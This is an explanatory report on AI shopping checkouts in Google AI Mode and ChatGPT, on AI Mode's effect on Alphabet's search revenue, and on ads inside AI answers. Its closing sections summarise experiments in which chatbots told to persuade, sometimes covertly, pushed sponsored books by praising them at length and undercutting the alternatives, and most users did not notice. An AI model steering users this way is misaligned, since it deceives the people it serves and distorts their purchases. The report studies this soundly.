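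Google named Adore Beauty, Kogan, Petbarn, the hardware chain Bunnings and the fashion retailer THE ICONIC as its first partners in Australia. ChannelNews' *Google Taps Aussie Retailers For AI Shopping Checkout Push* reported in June that checkout would start "soon" and cover one item at a time. Other Australian shops will have to wait for the integration hub in Merchant Center, which is due in early 2027, according to Google's *How to start UCP integration in Merchant Center*.

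Google added India, which wasn't in the May plan. *Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India* (Schwartz, 2026) reported on 1 December that Google's help page now described checkout with retailers in those three countries. Further down, the same page limits the feature to signed-in adults "in the US and for eligible merchants in India, Canada, Australia, and the UK". The first passage omits Canada, where checkout had been running for almost a month, so its list is incomplete. The second includes the UK, but it's unclear whether British shoppers can already use checkout or Google has only updated the page in advance.

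Google's pay-later promise is also hard to judge. In May, Google described pay-later options "embedded directly into Google Pay". It now offers payment in instalments for some purchases in AI Mode and Gemini, but shoppers choose "Pay over time" and then pick a plan on the merchant's website, which is less convenient. Google's help page doesn't name the lenders.

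## Whether people buy inside an AI answer

Neither Google nor the shops that sell through AI Mode appear to have published how many orders are placed there or what share of shoppers buy. The closest comparison is ChatGPT, where Walmart sold products for several months and found that shoppers were a third as likely to buy in the chat as on Walmart's own site. The two groups of shoppers may have differed, so the checkout wasn't necessarily the whole cause.

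### What Google and the shops have reported

On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Schindler told investors that the cosmetics chain Ulta Beauty had started selling through AI Mode and the Gemini app the week before. Neither Schindler nor Pichai said in their prepared remarks how many orders any shop had received, although Etsy and Wayfair had been taking orders in AI Mode for eleven weeks by then.

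Wayfair's chief executive, Niraj Shah, said after the third quarter that customers could "even complete a purchase" in Google's AI products, Digital Commerce 360 reported. His remark confirms that checkout was available but doesn't show how many people used it. Wayfair publishes the share of its orders that come from mobile devices (64.4% in that quarter), and the same figure for AI checkout would measure that use directly.

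Etsy said that visits from AI agents and assistants grew about fifteenfold in the year to the last quarter of 2025 but still made up less than 1% of its traffic (PYMNTS, *Etsy Looks to Agentic AI and Mobile to Restart Growth*). If total traffic was roughly steady, these visits made up less than 0.07% a year earlier. The share was still below 1% at the end of the second quarter of 2026 (Digital Commerce 360, 2026).

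Etsy's chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal, said these visitors were more eager to buy than others and spent more per order, and that a meaningful share were former customers coming back. But Goyal saw the biggest opportunity in using AI on Etsy's own site.

Shopify runs online shops for millions of businesses. In early March 2026, its president, Harley Finkelstein, said that only about a dozen of them were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. By the third quarter, orders from AI searches were 3.3 times as high as a year earlier, but Shopify called the starting level small and gave no figure for it (Rijo, 2026, *Shopify revenue gains 32% to $3.7bn as AI-referred orders rise 3.3x*).

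If AI searches had brought in one in every 1,000 Shopify orders in 2025, and total orders grew by 29%, as the value of sales did, AI searches would have brought in about 2.6 in every 1,000 orders in 2026. Shopify's figure also describes where customers came from, so it can't show how many paid without visiting the shop's site.

### Instant Checkout in ChatGPT

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in the United States on 29 September 2025, more than four months before Google introduced UCP checkout. A shopper tapped "Buy", confirmed the order, delivery and payment details, and paid without leaving the conversation. The shop then fulfilled the order, much as in AI Mode. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a service that at first handled only single-item purchases from American Etsy sellers, with more than a million Shopify merchants "coming soon".

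OpenAI charged merchants a small fee on each sale, whereas Google doesn't appear to charge one. OpenAI promised not to favour products with Instant Checkout in its results. But when several merchants sold the same product, it ranked them partly by whether they had Instant Checkout. So a merchant may have had a reason to offer Instant Checkout even if it expected few people to use it.

Walmart offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout from November, according to Search Engine Land. That was a tiny part of the half a billion items in its stores and online marketplace. Daniel Danker, who is in charge of AI and product design at Walmart, later told WIRED that the conversion rate for purchases inside ChatGPT was three times lower than on Walmart's website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). Danker called the experience "unsatisfying".

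By then Walmart had already decided to replace it. Danker told investors on 4 March that this was the "most rudimentary version" of shopping in ChatGPT and would be gone within a month (transcript of Walmart's *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026*, 2026). In the new version, tapping a Walmart product would open Walmart's assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT. The customer would be logged in, so Sparky could add the product to a cart they had been filling all week, apply membership benefits and suggest other things to buy. The customer could also leave and finish the order in Walmart's app the next day.

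OpenAI announced the change on 24 March in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026). It said the first version of Instant Checkout hadn't given merchants enough flexibility. Merchants would now use their own checkouts while OpenAI focused on helping people find products. Customers of Shopify merchants would pay on the merchant's site, in a browser window inside the ChatGPT app.

Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) describes the results as "lackluster". Shoppers may have disliked paying in a chat, but most also had few chances to do so. Only about a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through AI tools, so someone looking for a particular pair of shoes was unlikely to find a "Buy" button for them. The small number of merchants would have kept total sales low even if shoppers had loved the feature, but it doesn't explain Walmart's result, which was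 a rate rather than a total.

OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its AI agents, called dots, buy things for American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or Face ID (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI expects people to delegate more purchases to agents over time.

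The wallet may avoid the shortage of participating shops. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says businesses can accept it with their existing payment systems. But they must still allow AI agents, and Steele notes that some retailers ban them.

### Why a conversion rate can mislead

Axios and Search Engine Land report Walmart's ratio without the two rates behind it, which could be 1% and 3% or 5% and 15%. The ratio depends on whom Walmart counted. Someone who clicks through to a shop's website has already shown some interest in the product. If the chat figure included everyone who saw a "Buy" button, it would be lower even if the two checkouts worked equally well.

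The products may have differed too. PPC Land says the comparison was between products sold inside the chatbot and products that required a click to Walmart's site. People buy vitamins more readily than sofas, so a different mix of products could produce a gap by itself.

In an invented example, 11% of shoppers who are ready to buy complete a purchase, compared with 1% of those who are only browsing. These rates are the same in the chat and on the shop's site.

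| Checkout | Ready to buy | Browsing | Purchases | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the chat | 100 | 900 | 11 + 9 = 20 | 2% |
| On the shop's site | 500 | 500 | 55 + 5 = 60 | 6% |

The site's conversion rate is three times as high only because more ready buyers clicked through. Switching checkouts wouldn't change anyone's decision. If the chat had instead attracted the keener shoppers, Walmart's comparison would have made in-chat checkout look better than it was.

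People who came to Shopify merchants from AI services were nearly 50% more likely to buy than those from unpaid search results, and they spent 14% more per order, according to Shopify data in PYMNTS's *Retail’s Best Customer Now Arrives From ChatGPT* (2026). Together, that is about 70% more revenue per visitor. The AI may have persuaded some people to buy, but many had probably finished comparing products before they clicked. These customers were visiting the merchants' own sites, so the figures are not evidence that people will pay inside a chat.

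A fair test would randomly assign each shopper who selected a product to pay in the chat or on the shop's website, and would keep them in the same group on later visits. Both groups would see the same products at the same prices. With the 2,000 shoppers in the example, each group would have about 300 ready buyers and 700 browsers. Each would make roughly 40 purchases, a conversion rate of 4%, so the threefold gap would disappear.

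The results would have to include everyone assigned to a group, even people who ignored the button, because counting only those who used it would bring back the original problem. They should also cover several days, since some shoppers will start in a chat and finish elsewhere. A company would need about 7,000 shoppers in each group to reliably tell a 4% conversion rate from a 5% one, and Google and Walmart could surely find that many.

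Google could run this test with shops that support both "Buy now" and cart transfer. Comparing the people who choose each button wouldn't be enough, because loyal customers might prefer the shop's own site and people in a hurry might prefer to pay on Google.

The threefold gap did not come from a randomised test, but it is large, and it led Walmart to change how it sold through ChatGPT. It is decent evidence that Instant Checkout worked badly for Walmart, but weaker evidence about AI Mode, where shoppers may already have a card saved with Google and can buy several items from one shop and link a store account. Some of these features address the faults Danker described, but whether they raise sales is still unknown.

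### Copilot's figures and a survey of AI users

In January 2026, Microsoft announced Copilot Checkout, which lets people buy inside its Copilot assistant. The most encouraging number is second-hand, from the marketing agency Seer Interactive. Its *What Marketers Should Know About AI in the Ecommerce & Advertising Landscape* (2026) reports that shopping journeys with Copilot's help led to 53% more purchases within 30 minutes than journeys without it. That would mean, for example, 153 purchases per 10,000 journeys instead of 100.

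This result covers Copilot's help with shopping, not its checkout. People who ask an assistant about a product may already be more serious about buying it, and the 30-minute limit makes it hard to tell extra purchases from ones people would have made later anyway.

The same agency reports an even larger difference for Brand Agents, Microsoft's assistants for shops' own websites. At Alexander Del Rossa, which sells expensive sleepwear, the conversion rate was more than three times as high in sessions where customers used the assistant. Again, somebody who asks which pyjamas are warmest is probably closer to buying than somebody who glances at the home page and leaves.

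The research firm Forrester surveyed online adults in the United States, Britain and Canada in March 2026. Among regular users of "answer engines", its term for services such as ChatGPT, completing a purchase there was the least common use it asked about, while asking general questions and researching products were the most common. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* says the respondents were members of its online research community but doesn't give their number alongside the result.

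Purchases ranked low even though those respondents were already comfortable with AI. But the survey measured what people did, not what they were willing to do, and in March 2026 many of them couldn't have bought anything this way, particularly outside the United States. Forrester's explanation is that completing an order is emotional, and that a seller can easily lose the customer's patience or trust before the end.

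### What a shop gains and loses

The best commercial argument for checkout in a chat is that it removes steps where people might give up. A shopper on a phone may otherwise have to open an unfamiliar website, dismiss a cookie notice, create an account and type in a card number. Paying in the chat with a saved card and address skips most of this. The benefit should be greatest for small shops that few people have an account with, and smallest for a company like Walmart, whose regular customers have already saved their details.

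A shop may also reach people who weren't planning to shop. The top items in the search box of Walmart's app are groceries such as bananas, bread, milk and eggs, while the top two in ChatGPT were vitamin and protein supplements. Danker guessed that these sales began when people asked about starting a GLP-1 weight-loss drug and the answer mentioned the need for more protein. Danker considered the purchases additional to Walmart's normal business, but some buyers might otherwise have bought the same supplements with their groceries.

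The main argument against selling inside an AI answer is that a shop makes money from more than the item the customer came for, such as add-ons and memberships it can offer on its own site. Delivering a single item may also be expensive, while adding it to a grocery order costs very little.

Suppose 40 out of 1,000 shoppers buy on a shop's own site and the shop makes $15 of profit on each order, for a total of $600. In a chat, the shop makes only $10 per order because people buy fewer extras, so it needs 60 buyers to earn the same. Now suppose eight of the 40 site customers also join a loyalty programme and each brings in another $25 of profit later, raising the site's total to $800. If none of the chat buyers joined, the shop would need 80 buyers in the chat to match that, twice as many as on the site.

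So a chat checkout that doubled the conversion rate would only break even for this shop. A shop that sells replacement phone chargers and rarely sees the same customer twice might need only a much smaller increase. Any fee for the sale, like the one OpenAI charged, would raise the number of buyers both shops need.

Retailers have chosen different compromises. In March 2026, Gap said shoppers would be able to buy its clothes directly in Gemini and Google's AI search, while Sephora was launching a ChatGPT app with its loyalty programme built in and planned to add checkout later. Walmart uses its own assistant, Sparky, to keep control of which products customers see, and in what order, after they tap on a Walmart item. Smaller shops may not be able to afford their own assistant.

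Walmart had joined Google's checkout by October, despite its experience with ChatGPT. It may have decided that Google's version was better, or that even a weak checkout was better than leaving those customers to Target.

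## What AI Mode earns compared with ordinary search

Alphabet doesn't publish revenue per query for AI Mode or for ordinary search, so outsiders have to estimate the difference from its search revenue, a few measures in its filings and what its executives tell investors. On 28 October 2026, Schindler told investors that AI Mode queries were earning less than traditional ones, and that their rapid growth had affected search revenue.

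### Search revenue since the start of 2025

| Quarter | Search and other | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $50.70 billion | 10% |
| Q2 2025 | $54.19 billion | 12% |
| Q3 2025 | $56.57 billion | 15% |
| Q4 2025 | $63.07 billion | 17% |
| Q1 2026 | About $60 billion | 19% |
| Q2 2026 | $63.27 billion | 17% |
| Q3 2026 | $63.35 billion | 12% |

Google opened AI Mode to all Americans in the second quarter of 2025, and search revenue growth then rose every quarter until it reached the 19% that Alphabet reported in April 2026. If AI Mode was already reducing revenue during that year, other factors more than offset the loss. Growth eased in the second quarter of 2026, as Southern noted in *Google Search Revenue Growth Eases After A Year Of Acceleration* (2026), and then fell by five percentage points in the third.

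Part of that drop arises because each rate compares a quarter with the same one a year earlier, and the third quarter of 2025 was strong. Over two years, search revenue grew by about 31% to the second quarter of 2026 (1.12 × 1.17) and about 29% to the third (1.15 × 1.12), so two-year growth slowed by only two points. The fourth quarter will be compared with an even stronger one, because revenue grew by 17% in the last quarter of 2025. If revenue grows by 10% this time, the two-year rate will still be about 29%.

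Growth from one quarter to the next looks worse. Search revenue rose by only $80 million, or about 0.1%, between the second and third quarters of 2026, compared with more than 4% between the same quarters of 2025.

### The call of 28 October

Pichai told investors that the number of search queries was growing at its fastest annual rate in five years. Revenue from those searches had just had its slowest growth of 2026 and was about $1.6 billion below analysts' forecasts. Duane Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, gives a detailed account of how Alphabet explained this. (He runs a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, and is not the research firm Forrester.)

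Schindler named four causes of the slowdown since the second quarter:

- Exchange rates, which he called the largest single cause.
- Some retailers in the Asia-Pacific region cut their advertising after the European Union ended a customs exemption for cheap imports.
- Media and entertainment companies returned to normal spending after the football World Cup.
- AI Mode queries grew strongly, which "had an impact because of the lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode".

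Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, also pointed to the harder comparison with 2025 and expected it to last a few quarters. Schindler planned to bring ads in AI Mode to more users and queries, using formats such as multiturn ads.

Schindler ranked currency first among the causes but didn't say how many points each was worth. Forrester estimated from Alphabet's published figures that currency probably explained one or two of the five points that search growth lost. Exchange rates added about one point to Alphabet's total revenue growth in the second quarter. In the third, Ashkenazi described them as a slight headwind, although growth rounded to 25% with or without them. Alphabet doesn't publish a currency-adjusted figure for search alone, and search could be more exposed to exchange rates than the rest of the company.

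If Forrester is right about currency and Schindler is right about the ranking, AI Mode lowered growth by less than two percentage points (about $1.1 billion) between the two quarters. This limit applies only to the change since the second quarter, because AI Mode may already have been lowering growth before then.

The World Cup explanation fits the timing only loosely. The tournament ran from 11 June to 19 July, so nearly half of its days, including the final, were in the third quarter. The explanation could still be right if streaming services and broadcasters did most of their advertising before the first match.

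YouTube is a rough comparison, since it sells ads to many of the same companies but has no AI Mode. Its advertising revenue grew by 13% in the second quarter, according to Pichai. *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026) reports 9% growth in the third. That is a slowdown of four percentage points, compared with five for search. This suggests that causes outside AI Mode accounted for most of the slowdown in search, though the World Cup may well have mattered more to a video site than to a search engine.

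### Why the shares fell

Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.6% to $283.82 on 29 October. It was their worst day since the company went public in 2004 and cut its market value by about $482 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Is AI Mode doomed?*. Most of the fall came within hours of the results, with the shares down more than 10% in trading that evening, according to Love and Alba (2026), in *Alphabet stock drops after profit and sales fall*. Their headline is misleading about sales, which rose 25% to $127.58 billion but were slightly below forecasts.

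Investors had several other reasons to sell. Alphabet earned $2.12 per share, while analysts had expected around $3.01. Losses on its investments in other companies accounted for 55 cents of that 89-cent gap. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts the loss on those investments at $8.66 billion, compared with a gain of $10.73 billion a year earlier. Income from Alphabet's actual operations rose by 30%. (Press reports give net income as either $26.47 billion or $26.17 billion. The lower figure is the part available to holders of common stock.)

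Alphabet also spent $9.07 billion more cash than it brought in, including capital spending, a shortfall more than three times what analysts had expected. Ashkenazi said capital spending would "increase significantly" again in 2027. Alphabet depends heavily on search, its most profitable business, while it spends this much on data centres, so bad news about search was likely to alarm investors more than it would have a few years earlier. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, told Huamani that investors "need to see Search accelerating, not decelerating".

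No one can divide the 12.6% fall among these causes because all the news came out the same evening. Forrester also declines to blame search alone.

### From queries to revenue

Google's revenue from search ads is the product of four numbers: how many queries people make, what share of them show ads, how many clicks each query with ads produces, and the average price of a click. AI Mode could earn less because of any of the last three. In this invented example, it earns half as much as ordinary search in two different ways:

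| | Queries | Share with ads | Clicks per query with ads | Cost per click | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 1,000 | 20% | 0.25 | $1.00 | $50 |
| AI Mode with few ads | 1,000 | 10% | 0.25 | $1.00 | $25 |
| AI Mode with few clicks | 1,000 | 20% | 0.125 | $1.00 | $25 |

Google could fix the shortage of ads by showing them twice as often. But if people click half as often because the answer already gave them what they need, Google has to find twice as many suitable queries for ads or charge twice as much per click, and both are harder.

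Alphabet publishes figures for paid clicks and cost per click, which cover part of this calculation. In the third quarter, paid clicks grew 8% and cost per click grew 4%. Together, that is growth of about 12.3% (1.08 × 1.04), close to the 12% that Alphabet reported for search revenue.

The match is a fair check because paid clicks and "Search and other" both cover Google's search pages, Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play. Alphabet reports YouTube and partner websites separately. The two sides needn't agree exactly, because Alphabet calculates the cost per click only from revenue that depends on clicks. Neither measure separates AI Mode from the rest.

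Rijo reports that the filing also shows paid clicks up 11% and the cost per click up 4% for the first nine months of 2026. Clicks grew by only 8% in the third quarter, so they must have grown by roughly 12% or 13% in the first half. Growth in the cost per click hardly changed, so most of the slowdown was in the number of clicks.

This fits poorly with currency as the main cause. A stronger dollar reduces the dollar value of a click that sells for one euro, but it doesn't change how many people click. Schindler's ranking could still be correct. Because Alphabet rounds its percentages, growth in the cost per click may have slowed by up to 1.5 percentage points without the reported figures showing it. Prices in local currencies may also have risen faster and hidden the effect of the stronger dollar. Even so, growth in clicks slowed by at least three percentage points, and the retailers, the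 World Cup, the strong comparison or AI Mode must explain that slowdown.

### How a growing AI Mode lowers the average

AI Mode can lower Google's average revenue per query without losing Google any money. Suppose an ordinary query earns 5 cents, an AI Mode query earns 2.5 cents, and AI Mode initially handles 10% of 1,000 queries.

| | Ordinary queries | AI Mode queries | Revenue | Average per query |
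|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 | 100 | $47.50 | 4.75 cents |
| People make 200 extra queries in AI Mode | 900 | 300 | $52.50 | 4.38 cents |
| People move 200 ordinary queries to AI Mode | 700 | 300 | $42.50 | 4.25 cents |

In the second row, total queries have grown by 20% and AI Mode's share has risen from 10% to 25%. Revenue per query has fallen by about 8%, so revenue has grown by only 10.5%. That would disappoint an investor who expected revenue to grow as fast as queries, but Google has lost no revenue, because ordinary searches earn the same as before and the additional AI Mode queries bring in another $5.

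In the last row, people search no more than before. They have only switched to AI Mode, which earns less, so revenue falls by 10.5%. Average revenue per query is nearly the same in both cases, so a low average isn't enough to tell whether AI Mode is increasing Google's revenue or reducing it.

Schindler argued in February that AI features were increasing the total number of searches, and the record query growth supports this. Rising revenue and paid clicks rule out the possibility that AI Mode has been shrinking the whole business. But people could be making many extra searches while also moving some of their existing ones to AI Mode. To separate these effects, Google would have to withhold AI Mode from a random group of users for a few months, then compare how much each group searched and how many ads it clicked.

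Revenue per query also depends on how Google counts queries. Someone choosing a laptop might once have made three separate searches, and might now ask AI Mode one question and four follow-ups. If Google earns 15 cents in ad revenue from that shopper either way, and counts every follow-up as a query, its revenue per query falls from 5 cents to 3 cents. The number of queries would also rise without any more people shopping for laptops.

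Xinhua and Huamani both report Pichai's five-year record without giving a percentage. Revenue per query rose by about 2% if queries grew by 10%, but fell by about 7% if they grew by 20%. Schindler's remark fits a fall better, but revenue per query could still have risen if higher prices in ordinary search outweighed the effect of AI Mode.

### The contrast with AI Overviews

Google had given investors a more reassuring account of AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary results. In Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), Schindler said they earned at approximately the same rate as search without them. PPC Land reported that by July 2026 he was calling revenue from queries with AI Overviews "encouraging", even as Google extended them to more commercial queries. This is a weaker claim than his earlier one, though the difference may only be in wording.

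An AI Overview probably costs Google less ad revenue than an AI Mode answer, because the results page around it keeps its usual ads, while hardly anyone saw an ad in AI Mode for most of 2025.

People may also use AI Mode and ordinary search for different things. If AI Mode attracts more homework questions and fewer searches for plumbers, it will earn less per query even if Google is equally good at selling ads in both. A better comparison would use the same query in both. "Emergency plumber near me" might earn nearly as much in AI Mode as in ordinary search, even if AI Mode's average is far lower.

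### Is the gap temporary?

The most optimistic explanation is that AI Mode earned less because Google had barely begun to put ads in it. The strongest evidence is that Google officially offered those ads only in the United States throughout the quarter. If half of AI Mode queries came from other countries, which is a guess, AI Mode would have earned half as much per query as it could have, even if every American query earned its full value. Ads after follow-up questions were also new in the United States.

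Adding ads to AI Mode abroad won't raise revenue in proportion to the number of users, because a click in India or Nigeria usually sells for much less than one in the United States. Clicks in ordinary search sell for less in those countries too, so the gap between what AI Mode and ordinary search earn could still narrow.

Google has also closed a gap like this before. When it introduced Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, they earned less than longer videos. By October 2025, Shorts in the United States were earning more per hour watched than YouTube's traditional ads within videos, according to Alphabet. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because people watching Shorts see ads just by scrolling, whereas Google normally gets paid for a search ad only when someone clicks it.

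Forrester is more pessimistic. He points out that exchange rates settle, the World Cup is over and advertisers adapt to new customs rules, while AI Mode keeps growing because Google is promoting it. In his view, each additional AI Mode query earns less than an ordinary search, so the effect will grow until ads inside the answers earn more. He acknowledges that he has a commercial interest in the idea that money is moving into AI answers.

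His argument depends on how quickly the gap in earnings per query closes. If AI Mode handles 25% of queries and each earns 50% less than an ordinary one, Google earns an average of 12.5% less per query than it would without the gap. If AI Mode then grows to half of all queries and the gap stays at 50%, the reduction doubles to 25%. But if the gap shrinks to 20%, the reduction is only 10%, less than at the start.

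Even a permanent gap would slow revenue growth only while people are moving to AI Mode. Once AI Mode's share stops rising, revenue can grow as fast as before, but from a lower level. Investors would still have lost something, because the business would be smaller than they had expected.

The best reason to expect a lasting gap is that a good answer removes some of the need to click. Someone who wants to know which of two vacuum cleaners is quieter might once have visited three websites, one of them through an ad. AI Mode can answer in a sentence. Google can put more ads around that answer, but too many would make AI Mode less useful, and people can switch to a competitor. Advertisers might pay more for the remaining clicks, though, if they come from people who have finished comparing and are ready to buy.

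Both explanations are probably partly right. AI Mode was bound to earn less than ordinary search while it had official ads in only one country, and that part of the gap should shrink during 2027. The remaining gap will depend mainly on how often people click an ad in AI Mode compared with the same ad in ordinary search, and Google hasn't published that comparison.

There is little sign that Google is retreating from AI Mode. On 30 October, one user posted a screenshot of Google's search bar without the AI Mode button, and some outlets linked this to the fall in Google's shares. Rijo traced the story to that single post. The user still had AI Mode on other devices, and Schwartz couldn't reproduce the change. Google often tests such buttons, and it was expanding ads in AI Mode that week.

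### What advertisers are paying for

Overall, advertisers spent about 12% more on Google Search in the third quarter than a year earlier. Schindler said two groups had cut back, Asia-Pacific retailers and media companies, but their reasons were unrelated to AI Mode.

Advertisers would find it difficult to respond to AI Mode separately, since Google doesn't report its ad results separately. As a result, some of the revenue AI Mode generates can appear as revenue from ordinary search. Suppose a shop pays $2 per click and 5% of clicks lead to a sale, so each sale costs $40 in advertising. AI Mode then begins to supply a tenth of its clicks, and 10% of those lead to a sale. The shop's overall rate rises to 5.5% and its cost per sale falls to about $36. If it is willing to pay $40 per sale, it can raise its bid to $2.20 for every click, including those from ordinary search.

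Most of the extra money would then appear to come from ordinary search, even though AI Mode's better customers were the reason for it, so AI Mode would look less valuable to Google than it was. If AI Mode's clicks were worse than average, the shop would lower its bid everywhere, and ordinary search would lose revenue because of AI Mode.

Google's automated bidding reduces this problem, because it can set a different bid for each auction. A system that correctly predicted which AI Mode users would buy could bid $4 for their clicks and $2 for the others. Advertisers who use automated bidding have to trust Google's predictions.

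### The cost of an answer

Google's profit on a query also depends on the cost of producing the answer. A generated answer takes more computing than a list of links, especially when the model runs dozens of searches first. On Google's *Q4 earnings call* in February 2026, Pichai said the company had reduced the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% during 2025 through better models and more efficient use of its machines.

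Suppose an AI Mode answer earned 2.5 cents and cost 1 cent to produce at the start of 2025. If the cost then fell 78%, to 0.22 cents, the amount left over would rise about 50%, from 1.5 cents to 2.28 cents, with no additional ads. An ordinary query that earned 5 cents and cost almost nothing to answer would still leave more than twice as much.

The saving may be smaller in practice. Pichai's figure is for Gemini in general, not AI Mode, and a lower cost per unit saves less if each answer uses more units. A model that did about four and a half times as much work per answer would cancel the entire 78% saving. Longer questions, more background searches and more follow-ups all add work.

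Cheaper answers also don't raise search revenue, the figure that disappointed investors in October. They give Google more time to work out how to sell ads in AI Mode, because each answer without an ad loses less money. But Google still has to pay for the data centres. In February, it expected Alphabet's capital spending for 2026 to be $175 billion to $185 billion, or about nine months of revenue from "Search and other".

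## Whether users can tell ads from answers

An ad could affect someone reading an AI Mode answer in three ways. The reader might take the ad for part of the answer. The advertiser's money might change what the model recommends in the unpaid part. Or the reader might recognise the ad and lose trust in everything around it. Each can happen without the others, so each needs its own test.

| Possible effect | How to test it |
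|---|---|
| Readers miss the ad | Ask them to point out the paid items, and ask a group that saw no ads the same question |
| Payment changes the answer | Ask the same questions with ads switched on and off, and compare the recommendations |
| Ads lower trust in the answer | Show the same answer with and without ads to random groups, and compare how far people rely on it |

Payment can also influence an answer without adding a product to it. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) distinguishes mentioning a product from framing the choice, redirecting the user or shaping what the user wants. Software can reliably detect inserted ads, but there is less evidence that it can detect a sentence that makes a rival's product sound dull.

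Mistakes about ads matter more when people don't check the answer, and many AI Mode users don't. Search Engine Journal's *How Consumers Navigate High-Stakes Purchases In AI Mode* describes a usability study of 185 purchase tasks. In AI Mode, 74% of final shortlists came straight from the generated text. *The Funnels New Gatekeeper* (2026), by Citation Labs, the agency behind the study, adds that 64% of participants clicked nothing. People using ordinary search compared several sources more often.

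### Google's surveys and a warning about trust

When Google announced Highlighted Answers and Conversational Discovery ads in May 2026, it said that 75% of people reported making faster, more confident decisions with AI Mode. The figure comes from an online survey that Google commissioned from the polling company Ipsos in December 2025. The 13,189 respondents lived in 25 countries, had bought something in the past week that took some thought, and already used AI Overviews, AI Mode or both for shopping. Ipsos did not weight the results by each country's population.

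Surveying only current users makes a product look better than it is, because people who disliked it have often left. Suppose 1,000 shoppers try AI Mode and it helps 500 of them. If 400 of the others stop using it, a survey of the remaining 600 will find that it helped 83%, although it helped only half of those who tried it.

The respondents were also judging themselves, so they could say whether they felt confident but not how long the same decision would have taken in ordinary search, or whether they would have chosen better there. To find out, Google could randomly assign half of a group to AI Mode and half to ordinary search, time their decisions, and ask a month later whether they had kept what they bought.

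The survey is weakest as evidence about ads. In December 2025 Google officially showed ads in AI Mode only in the United States, and few people there had seen one. The 75% figure therefore describes AI Mode with almost no ads. The study of 4,773 Americans that Srinivasan cited in February is no better as evidence about ads, because Google didn't say in its summary whether the participants saw any.

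Ipsos got a much less favorable result when it asked about ads directly. In its January 2026 survey of 1,085 American adults, 63% said that ads in AI search results would make them trust the results less, according to EMARKETER's *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing in AI* (2026). The sample wasn't limited to satisfied users, but respondents were predicting their own reactions, and many people who say they dislike ads keep using free services that carry them.

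Dan Taylor, Google's vice president of global ads, has said that ads shown too early in an AI Mode conversation feel "intrusive" and create "a trust problem", according to PPC Land (2026). He gave the podcast host Eric Seufert an example in April 2026, in *Google navigates the AI advertising era*. If a runner asks AI Mode how to train for ten kilometres, Taylor said, an ad for shoes at that point would mean "you have lost my trust". But he said an ad might be welcome after a few follow-up questions, once the runner had learned that collagen could help the joints.

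Taylor's approach would reduce interruptions, but it could make ads harder to recognise. A collagen ad that appears just after an answer recommending collagen looks much more like advice than an unrelated ad for shoes does.

### What happened when a chatbot promoted books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the largest of the experiments on sponsored products, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to each choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Some used a search engine and others used a chatbot running one of five leading models. The software randomly made one in five displayed books "sponsored", so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

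| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Score for identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first, no label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions, no label | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, no label | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it, no label | 40.7% | 9.5% |

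Switching from search to chat made no significant difference by itself. Most of the effect came from telling the model to persuade. The model then wrote longer descriptions of sponsored books, by 67 words on average, and added caveats to the others. Conversations in which it undersold the unsponsored books were especially likely to end with the user choosing a sponsored one, but the researchers did not vary these tactics separately, so they can't be sure which of them worked.

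The share choosing sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower with the label and warning, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This doesn't prove labels are useless, because the published standard errors suggest the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The two groups also took part in separate rounds, one in January and one in February.

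The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering, and gave anyone who said no a score of zero. The 35.1% score is therefore not the share of people who saw the labels, since someone could see the word "Sponsored" and still think the chatbot's advice was fair. In the group with open persuasion and no labels, only 22.3% reported bias, but about 80% of the books those people named were sponsored.

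Participants could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about five percentage points in each persuasion group and by 1.2 points in the search group. So most people who had kept a promoted book still preferred it to the dollar. But an e-book costs less than $10, and someone steered towards an unsuitable refrigerator might feel differently.

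AI Mode's rows of sponsored products most resemble the chatbot that put sponsored books first and described them neutrally, except that Google labels its ads. There is no public evidence that Google tells AI Mode to push advertisers' products in its answers. Ads with text written by Gemini are closer to what the persuasion groups saw, because a model describes the paid product at length and tailors the description to the user's question.

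### Who notices the ad

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested ads written into the sentences of a chatbot's answers. The 179 participants used a chatbot with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads, running on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, so each of the six groups had only about 30 people. Participants didn't know the experiment was about advertising, according to the researchers' AIhub article, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026). About half of those shown labelled ads did not notice the label, which the researchers had modelled on Google Search's.

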